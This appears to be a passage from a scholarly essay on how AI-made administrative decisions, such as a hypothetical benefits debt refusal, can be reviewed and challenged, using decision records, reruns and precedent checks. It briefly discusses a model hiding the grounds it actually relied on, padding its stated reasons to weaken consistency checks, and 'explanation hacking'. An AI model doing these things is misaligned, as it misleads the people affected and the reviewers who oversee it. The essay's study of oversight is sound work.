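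A July ruling by the Punjab and Haryana High Court came closer to the harder question because it did not involve fake citations. Tax officials in Amritsar had sent a company, SRO India, a notice demanding an explanation, and had accidentally published an AI tool's suggestions for improving the draft along with it. According to Bar & Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions*, the judges held that officials are legally expected to examine and consider the facts before issuing such a notice. They quashed this one because the official had relied primarily on a tool that the statute did not authorise.

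### Does a person have to do the reasoning?

Pasquale would welcome that ruling. He argues that in many cases the law should require a human being to work out the reasons in response to what the person affected has argued, even if a machine can produce good reasons. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions. A computer can issue a ticket when a camera films a driver running a red light, and a website can handle an application for a fishing licence, as long as people can easily appeal to a human.

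Pasquale rejects one possible defense of Nevada's plan, that the system is like a law clerk who drafts opinions for a judge. He argues that a clerk has some experience of the world and can apply legal reasoning to it, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. He thinks a legal opinion should come from someone who has engaged with the case intellectually and emotionally and can understand what losing would mean for the person involved. He adds that cases like *Tickner* make the comparison irrelevant, because they require the decision-maker to consider the arguments personally, whoever writes the summary.

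On the opposing view, the existing standards for reasons are enough, and it does not matter who wrote the letter. If the claimant can show that the leaflet came too late to explain most of the debt, the refusal is open to challenge whether an official or a model relied on the leaflet. Courts applying *Porter* and *Vavilov* look at whether the reasons deal with the main issues, and a model that has read the whole file may do this better than an official who is short of time. Another American law professor, Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, thinks even rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it lets overworked officials make adequate decisions at an acceptable cost.

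Pasquale's point about predicting text is his weakest. How a system produces an argument does not determine whether the argument is good. The models that picked the legally correct state every time in the car accident experiment were also predicting text. Emotional engagement is not always an advantage, as the judges' unmentioned sympathy in the war crimes experiment suggests.

The opposing view has a more serious weakness. A good letter used to be fairly strong evidence that somebody had thought about the case, because it was hard to write one without doing so. A model can write the letter that relies on the telephone call as quickly as the one that relies on the leaflet, and a court applying *Porter* might accept both. If courts examine only the text, an office can obtain adequate reasons for whichever result it wants. Courts would still catch careless letters, but an adequate letter would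 no longer give much assurance that anyone had decided whether recovery was unfair.

The better half of Pasquale's argument comes from *Tickner*. When a statute gives an official the power to waive a debt, the legislature has chosen who should make that judgment. Under *Chenery*, judges may not substitute their own judgment for the official's, and by the same reasoning a software supplier should not be able to either. Someone with the power to waive the debt therefore has to form a view about the call, the leaflet and the savings, and be prepared to change the draft if it expresses a different view. The official need not write the draft, just as senior officials have long signed letters that their juniors wrote.

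Courts will find such a requirement hard to enforce. Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had thought about a sample of their decisions, but he notes that rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove, that audits cost money, and that the people who could order them often don't want them. The minister in *Carrascalao* lost because the court could work out how little time he had spent. SRO India won because an official uploaded the wrong pages. If the official had removed the tool's suggestions first, the company would probably never have known it had grounds to complain.

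## How could an AI system's judgment be made open to challenge?

SRO India found out how officials had drafted its notice only because one of them uploaded the wrong pages. An authority that wants people to be able to challenge its AI system has to decide in advance what to record, who will answer for each part of a decision and what a reviewer can change.

Suppose the benefits office lets a language model decide waiver requests on its own, and the claimant receives this letter: "We will recover the full £6,000. You have savings of £20,000, and you could have worked out the mistake from our leaflet. Most people in your district repay in full."

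She has four possible grounds of challenge:

- A fact is wrong, because her savings are £2,000.
- A cited factor is irrelevant, because her district has no bearing on whether recovery would be fair to her.
- The letter ignores an important factor, the telephone call in which staff told her the amount was right.
- The refusal may conflict with an earlier decision. In Case A, a tribunal whose decisions bind the office waived a debt because the office had made the mistake, although that claimant could have noticed it.

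Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or rerun. They deliberately set a low standard. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. The claimant's bank statement meets that standard, even if the office might still refuse the claim after correcting the figure.

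### What the office has to record

Brandes argues that a reader should be able to use a decision record to explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. These four uses lead to ten questions, which the office might answer like this in the claimant's case, mistakes included:

| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | The claimant says recovery would be unfair |
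| Why was the matter unsettled? | The statute does not define "unfair", and the factors conflict |
| What material did the decider use? | Her file, which shows savings of £20,000, and the leaflet |
| Who or what decided? | A named version of the model, under the office's instructions |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The power to waive; the model relied on savings, leaflet and district |
| What was the result, and what does it cover? | Refusal, for the whole debt |
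| What does the decision not establish? | That she was dishonest |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | That she has the savings |
| Can anyone derive it again? | The office can rerun the model, but the weighing may come out differently |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | Before a named review officer, for any error of fact or law |

Real records often contain much less. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

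None of the ten questions is about how the office decided similar cases. A record with answers to all ten can support the claimant's first three grounds, but it does not help her find Case A.

### Three faults in the letter

The claimant can easily correct the wrong savings figure once she has seen it. If the letter had mentioned only the leaflet, she might never have learned about the extra zero. Huang and Grote describe a similar problem with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change in the facts would have changed the result. A bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation reveals the error only if it happens to concern that ratio. Huang and Grote therefore recommend that the bank ask her to confirm the data it holds.

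To allow a challenge on this ground, the office must have kept each input and its source, and the staff who maintain the file must be responsible for them. The reviewer can order a correction and a new decision. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues add in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that the authority should preserve the version of the system that made the decision. Otherwise an investigator might test a newer version and learn little about the original refusal.

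People without access to such records can be unable to contest a decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a Houston school district that used a private company's statistical system to evaluate teachers and end some of their contracts. The company would not release its code or method. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this had denied them due process, because they could not meaningfully challenge the results.

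The district in the claimant's letter raises a question of relevance, since the office's information about it may be accurate. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the English rule that a decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They apply it to both building a model and using one. A reviewer can examine who selected the factors, what data trained the model and what information went into the individual decision, usually without needing to understand the model's inner workings.

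Cobbe and her colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and identify who is likely to have to answer at each stage. A manager may have asked the supplier for a system that predicts who will repay, and the district may have improved its predictions. If so, the manager must answer for asking for that prediction, because whether someone will probably repay is a different question from whether they should. The office needs to have kept the specification and the reasons for including each factor. The reviewer can order a new decision with the district removed from the file.

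Her challenge does not help other people in the district who may have received the same sentence. As Lyons and colleagues point out, an individual appeal may not reveal a systemic fault, and an ombudsman or an auditor is better placed to find one.

The telephone call could be missing from the model's explanation because the call log never reached the model, because the model received the log but did not use the call, or because it used the call without mentioning it. Cobbe and colleagues insist that the authority record what actually happens in each decision, because practice often differs from the written procedure. A record of the inputs would show whether the model received the call log, but not whether the model used the call.

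The reviewer can uphold this ground without knowing, because the claimant raised the call as a main point and the office has not answered it. The official responsible for waivers must answer it, and must have kept the claimant's request and the call log in order to do so. Lyons and colleagues use the Australian statement of reasons as a model. It sets out the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision, so it would have had to include a finding on whether the call took place.

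The next step depends on the reviewer's powers. An official or tribunal hearing a merits appeal can weigh the call and decide the case. A court on judicial review can normally only send the case back. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would simply repeat the original result. If the office gives the case back to the same model and tells it to consider the call, the model will write a sentence about the call, but it may refuse again for no better reason than before.

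### Checking a refusal against earlier decisions

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose testing a contested decision against formal rules the organisation wrote beforehand. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated fares rose by up to 30 per cent after a competitor went bankrupt. An airline could adopt a rule that a price band must stay within 30 per cent of its average over the previous five years, and a computer could check any fare against it. The researchers expect the method to work best where the regulation is very clear. Nobody can write such a rule for "unfair", but the office can use its past decisions instead.

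It would need a case base that lists, for every decision, the factors present, the factors cited and the outcome. Under the reason model, which requires decisions to respect the ranking of reasons set by earlier ones, a new refusal contradicts an earlier waiver when two conditions hold:

1. The new case contains every factor on which the earlier waiver relied.
2. The earlier case contained every factor on which the new refusal relies.

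If both conditions hold, each decision ranks its own reason above the other's. Case A meets the first condition, because the tribunal relied only on the office's mistake, which is also present in the claimant's case. It does not meet the second, because the refusal relies on the leaflet, the savings and the district. The claimant in Case A could have noticed the mistake but had no savings, and nobody mentioned a district. The refusal is therefore consistent with Case A.

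Once the claimant has won on her other grounds, the reviewer removes the district and corrects the savings to £2,000, which may change the result. If £2,000 is too little to count as the factor "has savings", the only remaining reason for refusal is that she could have noticed the mistake. That factor was also present in Case A, so the refusal now contradicts that case and the office must waive the debt. If £2,000 does count, the office may still refuse.

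The check would be worthless if the model could cite any factor, because it could then avoid following any precedent by citing a new one, as it did with the district. Somebody outside the model therefore has to control which factors are admissible. New factors can be added, but only after a person has accepted that they are relevant to fairness.

The office can run the check without a language model. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a small program that checks formal statements with a solver, software that searches for contradictions in logical conditions. The language model cannot influence the result. The paper cites Horty's observation that checking whether a whole body of precedent is consistent takes only a finite search, and notes that solvers exist to automate such searches.

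Old decisions may already conflict, however. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade secrets law in which one defendant loses and another wins with a weaker position. Together, the two decisions require opposite outcomes in a third case. An office that loaded thousands of its officials' past decisions into a case base would probably find many such conflicts. It could start with a smaller set that a tribunal had confirmed, and let people with authority over the office decide which conflicting decisions to keep.

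### Who assigns the factors?

The claimant's case now depends on whether £2,000 counts as savings. If the model that decides the case also labels the facts, it can make almost any refusal look consistent by choosing labels that fit the refusal.

Canavotto and Horty's distinction between base-level and abstract factors suggests how to divide the work between software and officials. Nobody disputes whether a base-level factor applies, but people may disagree about whether an abstract one does. Software can record that a claimant's account holds £2,000 and that she telephoned on a certain date. "Has savings" and "could have noticed" are abstract, so an official should decide whether they apply, and the claimant should be able to dispute the answer. Intermediate concepts can also change what past decisions require, as they did when Max asked for ice cream, so a supplier who designs them is making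 law without saying so. Someone with legal authority therefore needs to approve how the two levels connect.

Officials could use language models to produce a first draft of the labels. In Zhang and Ashley (2026), *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, human checkers agreed with language models' labels for 217 of 220 passages about trade secrets. But another model had written those passages, each two to four sentences long, to illustrate a single factor or none. A benefits file may contain several factors, contradictory evidence and many irrelevant documents.

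*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) has a language model argue both sides from earlier cases that nobody has labelled with factors. This saves work, but it would help a claimant less, because the comparison would again depend on how a model had read the files.

Experts can also settle many labels before any dispute arises. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes a University of Washington project that builds collections of cases to guide AI systems. Legal experts reviewed sample requests for advice and possible AI responses, and explained what would have changed their preferences, such as learning that many of the people involved were children. A language model then wrote new versions of each case that varied those features, and members of the public judged the versions and the AI's responses to them. Caputo wrote the essay in 2024,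 before the researchers had used the method to train a model.

Welfare advisers and experienced officials could do the same for overpayments by deciding versions of one case with savings of £500, £2,000 and £10,000. Without a collection of such decisions, the review officer has to decide the point alone. Suppose the officer rules that £2,000 is a modest reserve for someone on a low wage and does not count as savings. Case A then requires a waiver, and the claimant keeps her £6,000. If the office adds the ruling to the case base, the next claimant with £2,000 can rely on it.

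### Models told to use judgment

The office might use a general-purpose model that its developer has trained to exercise judgment, instead of building its own system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, because rules do not anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. It also warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

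They concede that relying on judgment means less "predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and that violations of a clear rule are easier to see. In their view, rules make most sense where errors would be severe, where individual judgment may be too unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The document therefore contains a few absolute prohibitions. Elsewhere, even its order of priorities is "holistic rather than strict", so a higher priority should usually prevail over a lower one, but the lower one still counts.

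Yuval Shany and colleagues, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, likewise read the constitution as mostly broad standards. Navon, who reviews it from the perspective of Jewish ethics, thinks it rests on an implicit assumption that ethics cannot be codified. That would put the constitution close to Dancy's side of the argument about principles.

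If such a model refuses a claim, the claimant is unlikely to find a sentence in the constitution that the refusal violates. The office's own instructions to the model matter more to her. Katz and Zamir found that a model told to follow the law could behave very differently from one told to do justice, so the record has to include the instructions, and the manager who approved them has to answer for them.

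More detailed guidance would not remove the difficulty. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts 56 rules from Claude's constitutions and measures how much five models disagree when each applies the same rule to the same situations. It then tests whether twelve interpretive strategies borrowed from law make the models more consistent. Drawing on earlier research, Caputo notes that the effect of a very general principle is also hard to predict, because a model told only to do what is "good for humanity" has to fill in the meaning from its training data. Caputo thinks examples can make such values more specific, much as precedents do for the words of a statute.

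*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes bringing legal reasoning and case-based methods into training, and suggests that institutions could require AI systems to justify how they interpret safety-relevant instructions. Such training could make bad refusals rarer, but it would not help a claimant who still received one, because she cannot inspect what the model learned from the examples. A case base outside the model would let her read the decisions and cite one in her challenge.

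A model that uses a case base still exercises judgment rather than merely following rules. It can weigh the file however it has learned to, and the program intervenes only if the result contradicts an earlier decision. Where the precedents permit both a waiver and a refusal, the model can choose either.

### Reasons that cost the model nothing

A sceptic could object that this attention to reasons is misplaced, because a language model can write a good paragraph for either result in seconds. A fuller record is a poor answer to this objection, because a model could fill in Brandes's ten entries as easily as it wrote the letter. As the paper puts it, "Requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer". Brandes altered a truthful record to show a disputed decision as unanimous, and the altered record still passed every automatic check.

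A better response is to test the reasons. A reviewer can give the same version of the model the same file with the savings set to zero. If the model waives the debt, the savings mattered. If it still refuses, the savings were not necessary for the refusal, but the leaflet and the savings might each have been enough on their own, so the reviewer has to remove both. Language models' output usually involves some randomness, so the reviewer needs to run each version of the file several times.

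The case base also helps because each reason the model cites limits what the office can decide for later claimants. If the office sends out whatever reason sounds best in each letter, it will soon contradict itself, and the program will detect the contradiction.

The model can weaken this check by listing every factor in the office's favour, since, as Mullins notes, a longer reason controls fewer later cases. The office could instruct the model to cite only the factors it needed, and auditors could rerun a sample of cases without the uncited factors to see whether the results stay the same. These measures give the stated reasons consequences that a well-written paragraph alone would not have, though they don't prove that the refusal was fair.

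### Grounds that nobody stated

If the model had relied on the district but left it out of the letter, the claimant would have nothing to object to, and a reviewer who read only the letter could not help her. The ten questions would not reveal that the model had used the district because, as Brandes concedes, nobody can tell from a record alone whether it is true. The case base would not reveal it either, because if the precedents allow both results, the model can choose between them on an unstated preference every time without creating a contradiction.

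Rerunning a claimant's file with a different district might show that her district affected the decision, a test that would not work on a human official. Huang and Grote propose letting the person affected run several such tests herself. Otherwise the authority can choose which explanation to give her and avoid the embarrassing ones, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote also argue that an inadmissible feature can be grounds for challenge without being the main reason for a decision. If changing only the claimant's district would have changed the result, she can challenge it even if her savings mattered more.

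The proposal has limits, some of which Huang and Grote raise themselves. A model might treat white men better without treating all white people or all men better, so testers have to try combinations of features. Ten suspect features give 1,023 combinations, even if they try only one alternative value for each. The authority also has to ration the questions, because someone who asks enough may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information.

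People may not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, lost job opportunities after automated personality tests, and he might not have realised that his condition was relevant to the tests. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the model, the field and earlier challenges. That would cost money, but without such help the right to question the model would mostly benefit people who already have good advisers.

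Auditors may eventually be able to look inside the model as well. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers on the numbers that three small language models compute internally as they process text. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether a passage contained each of 26 legal factors. A classifier that used only the words of the passage did nearly as well, so the experiment does not show that the models represented the legal concepts behind the wording. It also does not show that a factor influenced any decision. If a model has processed the claimant's address, its internal numbers will probably contain some trace of her district, whether or not the district affected the refusal.

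Changing one fact is simple when it has its own field on a form, but harder when a language model reads whole letters, because a person's education, first language and state of mind can all affect how she writes. The claimant could ask what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere, but she is much less likely to ask whether the model gave her account of the telephone call less weight because of her spelling.
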